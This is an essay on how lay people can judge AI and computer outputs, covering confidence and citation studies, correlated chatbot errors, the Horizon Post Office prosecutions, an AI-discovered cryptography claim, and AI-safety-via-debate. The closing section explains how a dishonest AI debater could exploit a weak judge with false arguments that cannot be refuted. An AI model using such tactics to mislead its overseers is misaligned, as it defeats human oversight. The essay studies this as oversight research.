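Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, ran experiments with 301 people. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Most knew too little about the subjects to judge for themselves. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigned to its own answer, which users normally don't see. They scored both by AUC, the chance that a right answer gets a higher rating than a wrong one. The models' internal confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78, while the participants' estimates scored 0.59 to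 0.60, not much better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

The researchers then varied the explanations. Longer ones made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". People did pay attention to such phrases, and their estimates were noticeably more accurate in cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence.

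Stated confidence could therefore be a useful sign if companies matched the wording to the probabilities. Someone who learns that an answer is doubtful can look elsewhere, though the wording would not supply the right answer, and the participants' own answers did not improve.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) are more pessimistic in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*. They use the word "Epistemia" for a condition in which plausible wording replaces evaluation, so that people feel they know something without having judged it. This describes many of the participants in these experiments well. But the paper also claims that nothing inside a language model separates true continuations of a text from false ones, and an AUC of 0.75 counts against that. The models contained information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but their default wording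 did not convey it.

Chatbots may also express doubt too rarely. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) describes a test in which five models answered 59 questions about points that official corrections had changed. Of the 127 answers that gave either the error or the correction, 57 (45%) gave the error. The other 168 answers gave neither, and only one of them said that the model did not know.

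### Explanations and sources

An explanation gives the user reasons to examine, which style alone does not. But by 2023 experiments had produced confusing results, and explanations had rarely helped people and AI together do better than either alone. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, proposed that explanations help only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer. Most tasks do not allow this, whatever the explanation looks like. If the chatbot tells the tenant that her landlord missed a 30-day deadline, she knows why she should win, but she still has to find out whether the deadline exists.

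A later experiment supports this theory fairly well. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people difficult factual questions and showed them a chatbot's answers, half of which were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

| What came with the answer | Users who agreed when it was right | Users who agreed when it was wrong |
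|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation only | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources only | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations increased agreement with right and wrong answers alike. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, as one would expect, since they make checking possible. When answers came with neither, people agreed with wrong ones more than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.

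Most of the participants, 189 of 308, never opened a source. When the chatbot was wrong, those who opened one reached the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who did not. Some of that difference may come from the kind of person who opens links.

Explanations did expose errors when they contradicted the answer. One wrong answer was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave the populations as about 213 million out of 430 million, which is just under half. A reader could check this answer with simple arithmetic, as Fok and Weld's theory requires. Readers agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted the answer, compared with 83% when it was consistent.

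Whether explanations do more good than harm depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. In the experiment, half the chatbot's answers were wrong, and users answered correctly 48% of the time with explanations alone and 53% with sources alone. If 90% of the chatbot's answers had been right and people had behaved the same way, they would have answered correctly 72% of the time with explanations and 69% with sources. A habit of agreeing with the chatbot helps when it is usually right, so experiments with many wrong answers make explanations look worse than they would be with a good chatbot.

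People seem to check when they are already suspicious, so those who most need to check may be the least likely to do it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that participants who used the underlying evidence tended to trust the AI less, while those who used the AI's explanations tended to trust it more. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

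Citations help only users who read them. According to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), earlier research found that citations can increase trust even when they support the answer poorly. In Colombia, Manrique and colleagues examined 5,140 legal citations from the 15 models. They found that 53.2% were correct, 45.2% referred to a real law that did not support the claim, and 1.6% referred to a law that does not exist.

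A user who only checks whether each cited law exists would catch about 3% of the bad citations (1.6 out of 46.8). To catch the rest, she has to read the law and understand how it applies, which takes expertise she lacks. Even that may not be enough. No5, a barristers' chambers in England, warns in an opinion piece that an answer can cite only real authorities and still misread them or leave out the strongest argument on the other side. Models that can search the web may cite better than these did, but answers with real links can have the same problems.

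### A second opinion from another model

The tenant could put her question to another chatbot. Suppose that each is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and that she starts at even odds. As with Goldman's experts, two matching answers with independent errors multiply her odds by 9 twice, to 81 to 1, or about 99%, while a second chatbot that simply copies the first leaves her at 90%. Between these extremes, let *ρ* be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 when they are independent and 1 when both always fail together. Both are right with probability 0.81 + 0.09*ρ* and both are wrong with probability 0.01 + 0.09*ρ*, so

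P(right | they agree) = (0.81 + 0.09*ρ) / (0.82 + 0.18*ρ*)

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this correlation for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three companies. Each model had to pick the better of two answers in 400 cases. The models were right about 92% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent models would. Putting 0.56 into the formula gives about 93%. A second chatbot of this kind would expose only about 40% of the first one's errors by disagreeing with it, whereas an independent one would expose 90%.

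Other studies measure different things but point the same way.

- On multiple-choice questions about Colombian law, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of all 15 was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time.
- Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on a public test. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices.
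- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The usual figure for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

Models from the same company tend to share more errors, but using models from different companies does not solve the problem. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that more accurate models had more errors in common, even after allowing for company and design. Nobody has established exactly why, though shared training data is one likely cause. On three of the 59 questions about corrected texts, all five models gave the outdated version, so a user who consulted them all would have seen them agree on the wrong answer.

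A weaker adviser that makes different mistakes can be just as useful for confirming an answer as a stronger one that makes similar mistakes. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of leading models and small open models were barely correlated (0.07), although the small models were right just 66% of the time. If one of these small models agrees with a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, confidence in the answer rises to about 93%, as it did with the strong but similar model. The tenant would do better to consult an accurate source that makes different mistakes, such as a housing charity's adviser, provided that the adviser doesn't just ask a chatbot.

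Asking a chatbot the same question again is an unreliable way to check its answer. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed tests in which GPT-4.1, an older model, answered very hard science questions 50 times each. It gave the same answer at least 40 times on 77% of the questions, and 48% of those repeated answers were wrong. Consistency was still a weak sign of accuracy, but it was less informative for GPT-4.1 than for a smaller model that was about as accurate.

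Disagreement between chatbots is more useful than agreement. If two equally good chatbots contradict each other on a yes-or-no question, each has a 50% chance of being right, however closely their errors correlate, so the tenant knows she needs another source. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) automates this check by measuring how low a probability a second model assigns to the first model's answer and sending doubtful cases to a stronger model.

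People tend to give too much weight to agreement. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave 348 people advice from one, three or five AI advisers, each a simple program that was right 70% of the time. In one task, participants guessed whether someone earned more than $50,000. When all three advisers contradicted a participant's correct guess, the participant kept it only 21% of the time, compared with 60% when one of the three agreed with the participant. Three advisers helped people more than one did in two of the three tasks, but five helped no more than three.

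Following a unanimous panel can be reasonable, since panels that agree are often right. But *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) kept an AI's accuracy at 75% whether or not the separate signals behind its advice agreed, and people still followed the advice more when the signals agreed.

### Advice as a credence good

The economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term *credence good* in 1973 for something whose quality buyers cannot readily judge even after they have used it. A diner knows whether a meal was good once she has eaten it, but a patient who has had her appendix out feels much the same whether or not it was diseased. If a chatbot wrongly tells the tenant that she has no claim, she will probably give up and never learn of the mistake. She then can't judge from her own experience whether to trust it next time.

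Sellers of credence goods can exploit buyers' ignorance by doing too little, doing too much or charging for work they have not done. Uwe Dulleck, Rudolf Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter (2011) tested remedies in an experiment in which 936 people played buyers and sellers. Only the sellers knew which treatment a buyer needed. Making sellers liable for solving the buyer's problem improved the market greatly, but letting them build a reputation with buyers made little difference.

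Another remedy is to separate diagnosis from sale. Janet Currie, Wanchuan Lin and Juanjuan Meng (2014) sent students posing as patients with mild, flu-like symptoms to hospitals in China, where doctors had a financial incentive to prescribe drugs. Doctors prescribed antibiotics much less often when the students said they would buy any medicine elsewhere.

All three remedies apply differently to chatbots than to these sellers. Liability worked in the laboratory partly because everyone could see whether a treatment had solved the problem. The tenant may not know she has anything to sue over, and chatbot developers generally warn users against accepting answers uncritically. Separation is easier, because a company that sells only subscriptions gains nothing directly by telling her to hire a lawyer, although it would if law firms paid it for referrals.

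Reputation may work better for chatbots than for mechanics, because experts can put the same questions to every model and publish the scores. In the Colombian test, 90.3% of GPT-5.4's citations were correct, compared with 23.1% for the worst model. The models also ranked in nearly the same order on multiple-choice questions as on written answers, with a rank correlation of 0.94. The tenant may therefore learn more from knowing which model she is using than from the style of its answer. But the score has to cover her kind of question, and even the best models in the Colombian test gave many poor answers.

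### What an adviser owes someone who cannot check

Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, propose three conditions, beyond basic accuracy, that a system must meet before a user is justified in relying on its answer:

- *Epistemic humility*: the system makes its limits clear when the user is deciding whether to rely on it, and tells her what to do about them. It keeps doing so if she presses it for reassurance.
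- *Epistemic access*: she can see which evidence supports which claim, and can question or correct the answer.
- *Resistance to epistemic injustice*: the system takes what she knows and has experienced seriously.

Under the first condition, the chatbot might tell the tenant that deposit rules vary by region and that she should look up the rules in hers before writing to the landlord. This is much more useful than a general warning that the chatbot can make mistakes.

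The second condition is harder to meet for the people who need it most. Karnatak and colleagues insist that users must be able to tell whether a citation supports the claim. The tenant often cannot do this, though a lawyer often can. Since all three conditions are necessary, she would then be unjustified in relying on the chatbot even if it were right 99.9% of the time on questions like hers and she had seen good evidence of this. A reliabilist would reject that conclusion, and so would most people who take a doctor's advice. The condition makes more sense if someone else can check the citation for the user.

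*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from researchers at Google, calls for demonstrable competence, falsifiability and "epistemically virtuous behaviors". It also calls for technical systems that record where information came from, and "knowledge sanctuaries" to protect people's ability to think without AI. Demonstrable competence fits the evidence on lay users better than access does, because independent experts can demonstrate it. But it leaves open who chooses the test questions and what score is high enough, and a developer has an interest in both. Falsifiability protects the tenant only if somebody tries to prove the chatbot wrong.

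Karnatak and colleagues acknowledge that they do not yet have a way to measure whether a system meets their standard. Testers could adapt the experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, showing lay people a mixture of right and wrong answers and measuring how much more often they accept the right ones. In that experiment, the difference was only five percentage points even with the best format, which gave sources without an explanation. The questions were unusually misleading, so a fair test would need to use questions people really ask.

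## Horizon and a withheld cryptography finding: institutions that vouch for a machine

People who cannot judge a machine's output often rely on an institution that vouches for it. The British Post Office vouched for its accounting system, Horizon, for about two decades, and courts convicted hundreds of people because of the system's unreliable figures. On 5 December 2026, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their models had found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet, but they kept the methods secret. The public could not check either claim, but it has much better reasons to believe the AI companies' claim than the Post Office's.

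### The Horizon prosecutions

Subpostmasters run most British post offices as small businesses under contract to the Post Office, which the government owns. Horizon was ordinary accounting software, not AI, supplied and maintained by Fujitsu, a Japanese computer company. The Post Office first used it in 1996 and introduced it nationally from 1999. Horizon calculated how much cash a branch should hold, and if the branch held less, the Post Office generally demanded that the subpostmaster pay the difference. Some paid from their savings. Others had to sign accounts they did not believe in order to open for business, and the Post Office prosecuted many of them for false accounting.

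Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting on evidence from Horizon, according to the Law Society Gazette. The Post Office brought most of the cases. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) counts 90 convictions in the 11 years before 1999, most of them after Horizon's first use in 1996. The rate rose from about eight a year to more than fifty. Subpostmasters could have become much more dishonest, Horizon could have been catching thieves whom older methods had missed, or the software could have been wrong. The Post Office could have investigated the last possibility by trying to trace the missing money in a sample of cases.

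Seema Misra, who ran a Post Office branch in Surrey, went on trial in 2010 for stealing about £74,000. The judge told the jury there was no direct evidence that she had taken any money, and a search of her home had found nothing incriminating. The case depended on Horizon's figures. Her lawyers repeatedly asked for more of the system's records, but judges refused to order the Post Office to hand them over. The jury convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant. Judges commonly refuse requests for such records when computer evidence is in dispute, according to *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020), published by the Institute of Advanced Legal Studies in London.

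### The presumption that computers work

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who wanted to use a computer's records as evidence in an English criminal court to show that the computer was working properly, or that any fault had not affected the records. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended abolishing this requirement. The Law Society Gazette reports that the Post Office had supported the change, complaining that prosecutions might fail merely because evidence did not meet "technical requirements".

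Since then, courts have presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that if the defence can show that the software may have been faulty, the prosecution has to prove that it worked.

In practice, subpostmasters could rarely show this. Fujitsu held the detailed records, and Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* points out that subpostmasters were neither computer experts nor forensic accountants. Each also saw only their own shortfall, and many say helpline staff told them nobody else was having the problem.

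The presumption also encourages a mistake about probability. Suppose that 10,000 branches draw up accounts every month, and that a software fault creates a false shortfall in one set of accounts in 10,000. The software is free of such errors 99.99% of the time, but over a year's 120,000 sets of accounts it still produces 12 false shortfalls. If theft causes another 24, a third of all shortfalls are false. Prosecutors see only the branches with shortfalls, so a jury can learn very little about the case in front of it from the 99.99% figure. The relevant rate is the share of disputed shortfalls that are false.

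### What the Post Office and Fujitsu knew

Shortly before Misra's trial, Post Office and Fujitsu staff met to discuss a fault that had caused errors in the accounts of about 40 branches. Notes of the meeting included a warning that news of the fault could affect court cases in which branches disputed Horizon's figures. Nobody told Misra's lawyers. Fujitsu staff could also change branch accounts remotely, sometimes without the subpostmaster's knowledge, though the Post Office denied this for years.

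In 2013 a barrister advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer who had given expert evidence for it had known about bugs and had not disclosed them. The Post Office stopped using him as a witness but did not tell the people it had already prosecuted with his help, including Misra.

The courts changed course only after 555 subpostmasters sued. In December 2019 a High Court judge found that faults in Horizon could create false shortfalls and had done so on many occasions. He compared the Post Office's denials to maintaining that the earth is flat. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's, because the Post Office had known of serious questions about Horizon and failed to disclose them. In May 2024 Parliament passed an act to overturn the remaining convictions all at once. Computer Weekly's *Post Office chair defends ‘inappropriate and harmful’ position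 on Capture appeals* puts their number at around 900.

Redress is still incomplete. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) separately prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters with the Post Office's support. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reported in July that the department's review of these cases was moving slowly. The Post Office is also contesting three appeals over older systems, two of them about a program called Capture. Its chairman told a parliamentary committee in January that legislation should overturn such convictions, but he now says that the Post Office has legal duties as the original prosecutor.

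### For and against the presumption

The main argument for the presumption is that almost every prosecution now involves some computer evidence. The Law Society of Ireland's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules* (2025) reports a concern that proving every device works could slow cases. The Ministry of Justice notes that a revived section 69 might cover text messages and social media posts. Guilty defendants could also escape conviction by exploiting a missing certificate.

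The presumption may not have caused the Horizon convictions, either. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* says its author knows of no subpostmaster's case in which anyone quoted the presumption. The Ministry of Justice blames deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence. Section 69 was also weaker than it sounds. In 1993 the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's tills had been working. Fujitsu employees kept signing statements in almost the words of section 69 long after its repeal, and the judge in the 2019 case found that this was standard company wording. Restoring the section might only have led prosecutors to get another standard statement from Fujitsu.

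Critics of the presumption argue that it makes the person with the least access to the system look for its faults. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, said in February 2026 that a lone defendant cannot look inside the "black box" (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). Lord Arbuthnot, a longtime campaigner for the subpostmasters, responded to the fear of delay in March. According to Parallel Parliament, he pointed out that France, Germany and India are stricter about computer evidence and that their criminal courts still function. CILEX, a lawyers' professional body, expects in its submission *Use of evidence generated by software* (2025) that lawyers would soon agree on what proof is normally enough.

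Chakrabarti proposed a compromise that would meet most of the objection about cost. Courts would admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it or could reasonably challenge it. Otherwise, they would have to be reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Most text messages and photographs would need no further proof, but a disputed shortfall would. This works only if the defence can see enough of the system to raise a reasonable challenge. Another peer, Baroness Kidron, asked in the same debate how someone without proper access could do that. Judges had refused Misra this kind of access.

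The ministry would instead limit any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of AI, and exclude evidence that a device merely records. That seems sensible for photographs and emails. It is less convincing for breathalyser readings, which the ministry also wants to exclude, because a breathalyser calculates its result.

The government took evidence on the presumption from January to April 2025. In February 2026, according to Parallel Parliament, Lord Beamish told the House of Lords that a postmistress in Northumberland, whom the Post Office had prosecuted in 1998, had received the letter overturning her conviction the previous Saturday. In March, Chakrabarti withdrew her amendment after talks in which the minister, as Arbuthnot understood her, preferred to change court rules instead of the law, so the presumption stayed in place. By September, the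 government that had asked for evidence was out of office, and the government's website still said a summary of the responses would come "in due course".

### Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707

In US federal courts, Rule 702 requires anyone who offers an expert's opinion to show that it will probably help the jury, that it is based on enough data, and that the expert used reliable methods and applied them reliably. A party may be able to avoid these requirements by presenting a machine's output without an expert. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, gives the example of a witness who presents a facial recognition match but only pressed the button and has no idea how the system works.

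To close this gap, the committee proposed a new Rule 707 and published it for comment in August 2025. Under the text in the committee's December report (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2025), machine-generated evidence offered without an expert would have to meet Rule 702's requirements if the same conclusion from a witness would. "Simple scientific instruments" would be exempt.

Critics disagreed about what was wrong with the proposal. The American Association for Justice (AAJ, 2026), which represents trial lawyers, objected that "machine-generated" covered far more than machine learning. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) thought the rule would encourage people to offer unreliable evidence. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that courts can already admit AI evidence without an expert (Law360, *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*). Roth seems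 right, since the rule would add a requirement where there may now be none.

In May 2026 the committee rewrote the rule. The new draft covers only AI, requires advance notice to the other side, and normally requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, other proof, such as convincing validation tests, could be enough. The committee decided not to publish this version yet and planned to consult technology experts and others at its autumn meeting. It would have to invite public comment again before the rule could go forward.

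Under the draft's explanatory note, if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should usually find that its reliability has not been shown. But an expert can overcome this by explaining how developers trained the system and presenting studies that show a low error rate. This is close to Durán's computational reliabilism, except that the court starts from doubt. Judges should also consider whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system and whether the opposing side has access to it, and Horizon would have done badly on both.

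However, the revised rule might not have applied to Horizon. It defines AI as a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set, and an ordinary accounting program may do none of these. Narrowing the rule answered the complaint that it was too broad, but courts can also convict people on evidence from conventional software.

### The cryptography announcement of December 2026

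In their joint statement, OpenAI and Anthropic said their researchers had separately found the weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. They do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand future quantum computers. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

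They had told the US government first. On 2 December, three days before the statement, the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to move to the new standards faster. The agency called the discoveries a "significant threat", according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic rush to tighten AI safeguards after finding cryptography flaws*. Apple, Google, Oracle and Cloudflare joined OpenAI and Anthropic in calling for faster adoption of encryption that can withstand quantum computers. Their support does not confirm the discovery, because a company could want the switch only because it fears quantum computers, without having seen any of the secret evidence.

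All of these parties have their own interests. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public and needed to impress investors while persuading governments that their models were not too dangerous. A major discovery impresses investors but makes governments harder to reassure. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the NSA had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. In their statement, the companies argue that slowing such research would not stop adversaries, an argument that also defends work they want to continue.

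OpenAI and Anthropic are rivals, and each would normally gain by exposing a false claim from the other, so they are less likely to help each other exaggerate. But both benefit if people believe that AI is very powerful, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two laboratories with opposite interests.

The NSA's position is more complicated because it both protects government secrets and breaks other countries' codes. A weakness that nobody else knew about could have been valuable to it, and pressing people to switch reduces that value. But cryptographers have reason to be wary of the NSA's advice. In 2013 the US standards agency told people to stop using a method for generating random numbers that the NSA had promoted, because of concerns that the NSA had built in a secret way to break it.

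The companies also acted on their warning by moving up the switch of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. They say that they have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and that they are adding safeguards to stop models from helping with new attacks. Switching early takes money and engineers' time, though less than it seems, because both companies would have had to switch eventually.

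Anthropic's record in this field also makes the December announcement more credible, even though the new finding is secret. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) gave details of attacks on two algorithms, including a new attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. The attacks did not affect systems in use.

How much confidence an outsider needs depends on the decision. Suppose hurrying the switch costs a bank an extra $1 million, and an attack before a slower switch was finished would cost it $50 million. Hurrying is worthwhile if it has more than a 2% chance of preventing such an attack. A jury, however, needs to be close to certain before it convicts. A secret finding that several parties have vouched for may therefore be enough for the bank to act on, but evidence of the same quality would not be enough to send Misra to prison.

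### Showing an ability without revealing the method

The companies could in principle give stronger evidence and still keep their methods secret. Factoring is the simplest example, whatever kind of weakness they found. Suppose someone claims to have a fast way of finding the prime factors of large numbers. A challenger sends the number 8,051, and the claimant answers 83 and 97. Anyone can multiply these to check the answer, but it does not reveal the method. A real test would use a number with hundreds of digits, so that nobody could factor it by ordinary methods.

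The challenger has to choose the number. Otherwise, the claimant could multiply two large primes and then pretend to discover them. The challenger should also set several numbers, since some have special properties that make them easy to factor.

A similar test works for digital signatures, which prove that a message came from the holder of a secret key. A tester creates a new key, keeps it secret and asks the claimant to sign a message of the tester's choice. Anyone can then check the signature. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) notes that when the claimant shares the program, as with the July attack on HAWK, people can run it and see whether it recovers keys and signs real messages.

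These tests need a complete attack that someone can carry out. If a discovery makes an attack a thousand times faster but the attack would still take a billion years, nobody can demonstrate the discovery by running the attack. Cryptography Engineering suggests that a formal proof in Lean can help here, although experts may still have to check that the theorem is stated correctly. Publishing the proof would reveal the idea. *Zero-knowledge proofs* can convince someone that a proof exists without revealing it, but constructing them for long arguments takes a lot of computation.

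Even a successful test shows attackers which kind of system has a weakness. The companies could avoid this by running a test privately for outside cryptographers, who would publish only their verdict. The public would then have to trust those cryptographers, much as Ortmann thinks biologists have to trust the people who tested AlphaFold.

### When an endorsement is worth something

An endorsement is good evidence only if the institution would probably have refused to give it to a faulty system. Suppose an inspector approves 95% of sound systems and 10% of faulty ones. Her approval multiplies the odds that a system is sound by 9.5. The Post Office defended Horizon even after it learned of serious faults, so its assurance multiplied the odds by roughly 1. Juries who took that assurance seriously because it came from a large public institution were relying on almost worthless evidence.

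An inspector can refuse approval to faulty systems only if she has enough *access* to find the faults. Fujitsu had this access, unlike the subpostmasters. She also needs *independence*, because access is useless if she doesn't want to report what she finds. The Post Office was Horizon's owner, the supposed victim of the thefts, the investigator and the prosecutor. A court could have appointed an expert with no stake in the result and provided Fujitsu's records.

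The institution also needs to be penalized when it is wrong. For years the subpostmasters were penalized instead, and the Post Office even collected money from them for losses that did not exist. It later spent more than £100 million of public money defending its position, Lord Beamish told the House of Lords, according to Parallel Parliament. A penalty that comes after twenty years and falls on taxpayers gives the people who vouch for a system little reason to be careful. Liability also works only if somebody can discover the mistake, so it protects buyers of credence goods imperfectly.

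A *route of appeal* helps because the people whom a mistake harms often know about it first, as Misra knew that she had not stolen the money. Konrad and colleagues include such a route among six requirements for authorising an AI system, and would withhold authorisation if any one were missing. That is a better rule than averaging, since no amount of access would have made up for the Post Office's lack of independence. Konrad and colleagues would also measure how appeals turn out. A checklist might have recorded that Horizon's users could appeal, because they had a helpline, auditors and the courts, but a count of how many disputes they won would have been more revealing.

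The cryptography announcement does reasonably well on access and cost, less well on independence, and badly on appeal. An outside cryptographer who doubts the finding has nothing to examine and nobody to appeal to. The joint statement gives no date for publishing the methods. The companies could improve this by promising to publish them on a fixed date, after most important systems have switched. Critics could then expose any exaggeration, which would make exaggerating riskier now.

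## Debate experiments: a weak judge and a strong adviser

A colour-blind woman holds two balls that look identical to her, and an adviser tells her that one is red and the other green. She doesn't trust the adviser, but she can test the claim. She puts the balls behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, brings them out and asks the adviser whether she swapped them. If the balls are identical, the adviser can only guess and will be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is (1/2)²⁰, less than one in a million.

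The woman ends up with good evidence of something she can't see, from a source she doesn't trust. Croesus also tested Delphi with a question whose answer he knew, but he then had to assume that an oracle that could tell what he was cooking could also foresee a war. The woman doesn't need that kind of assumption, because the adviser claims to be able to tell the balls apart and must be able to do so to keep identifying the swaps. Mathematicians have extended this kind of test to much harder questions. AI researchers hope to extend it to questions that nobody can state formally, and they have begun to measure how well people and weak AI models can judge the arguments of stronger models.

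### Interactive proofs

Computer scientists call this kind of exchange an *interactive proof*. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985. A judge with limited time exchanges messages with a *prover* that has unlimited computing power and may be lying. An honest prover must be able to convince the judge of a true claim, and no prover may have more than a small chance of convincing the judge of a false one. Unlike the Lean code for the Riemann hypothesis, an interactive proof doesn't have to contain the whole argument, which may be far too long to write down.

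The theorem IP = PSPACE establishes how much a judge can check in this way. IP is the class of yes-or-no problems that have interactive proofs. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve, given enough time, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. One such problem is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of moves. Adi Shamir proved that the two classes are the same, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan. A judge with far too little time to solve such a problem can therefore check a powerful prover's answer in a fairly short conversation.

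The method works because two different polynomials rarely agree. Suppose the prover claims that exactly *k* of the 2¹⁰⁰ ways to set 100 switches satisfy some logical formula. The judge can't try them all. Instead, she turns the formula into a polynomial that equals 1 for every setting that satisfies it and 0 for every other, and does all her arithmetic with remainders after division by a prime larger than 2¹⁰⁰. The conversation then goes as follows:

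1. The prover sends a polynomial *f* in one variable. It is supposed to give the number of satisfying settings with the first switch off, *f*(0), and with it on, *f*(1). The judge checks that *f*(0) + *f*(1) = *k*.
2. If *k* is wrong, *f* must be wrong too. The judge picks a random number *r* and asks the prover to justify the value *f*(*r*).
3. If *f* has degree 30, a false version can agree with the true one at no more than 30 of the more than 2¹⁰⁰ possible points. So *f*(*r*) is almost certainly false as well, and the prover has to defend it with another polynomial, this time for the second switch.
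4. After 100 rounds no switches are left, and the judge can compute the final value herself.

A prover who starts with a lie has to keep telling new ones until it reaches one the judge can catch.

The theorem does not assume that the prover is honest, but it does assume several other things. The question must have an exact formal statement, the judge must follow the procedure without mistakes, and the prover must be unable to predict the judge's random choices. Nobody knows how to turn a question about a tenancy agreement or a cancer treatment into a polynomial. An honest prover may also need far more computing power than any real machine has.

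### Two advisers who argue

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed replacing the algebra with a second adviser. They intended debate mainly as a way to train AI systems on questions that people can't judge directly:

1. Two AI systems, Alice and Bob, see a question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
3. A human judge reads the debate and decides which of them gave the most useful true information.
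4. One system's gain is the other's loss, and both learn from many such debates how to win.

In their example, Alice and Bob debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge follows only this line of argument and never hears about the beaches or the weather. But if both debaters always choose their best reply, the winner of that line probably had the better answer overall. Similarly, someone who barely knows the rules of Go can tell which of two masters is stronger by watching them play and looking at the final score.

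With perfect play, debate can also settle any question in PSPACE. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,500 primes below a million, when there are 78,498. She must also state how many are in each half of the range. The true counts, 41,538 and 36,960, add up to 78,498, so at least one of hers is wrong, and Bob points to it. She splits that half in two and gives a count for each part, Bob points again, and after 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to check whether that number is prime. A judge who heard from Alice alone could check only answers that come with short proofs, such as the factors of a large number.

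Irving and colleagues call these results analogies, because real judges are not algorithms and real debaters do not play perfectly. Debate works in practice only if lying is harder than refuting a lie, a question they leave to experiments. In their own small experiment, the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from only six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two competing systems chose which pixels to show it. These systems could pick misleading pixels but could not fake them, whereas debaters who argue in words can invent a quotation.

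### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Bob caught the lie about primes because he knew the true count for every range. A real debater has limited computing power, which Alice can exploit.

Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime. Bob runs a quick test that shows it is not, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. Alice divides the smaller numbers into ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but to find out which, he would have to factor the number, and that could take longer than the age of the universe. If he guesses, he will probably challenge a true claim and lose. The judge could settle this dispute by running the quick test herself, but most long arguments have no such test.

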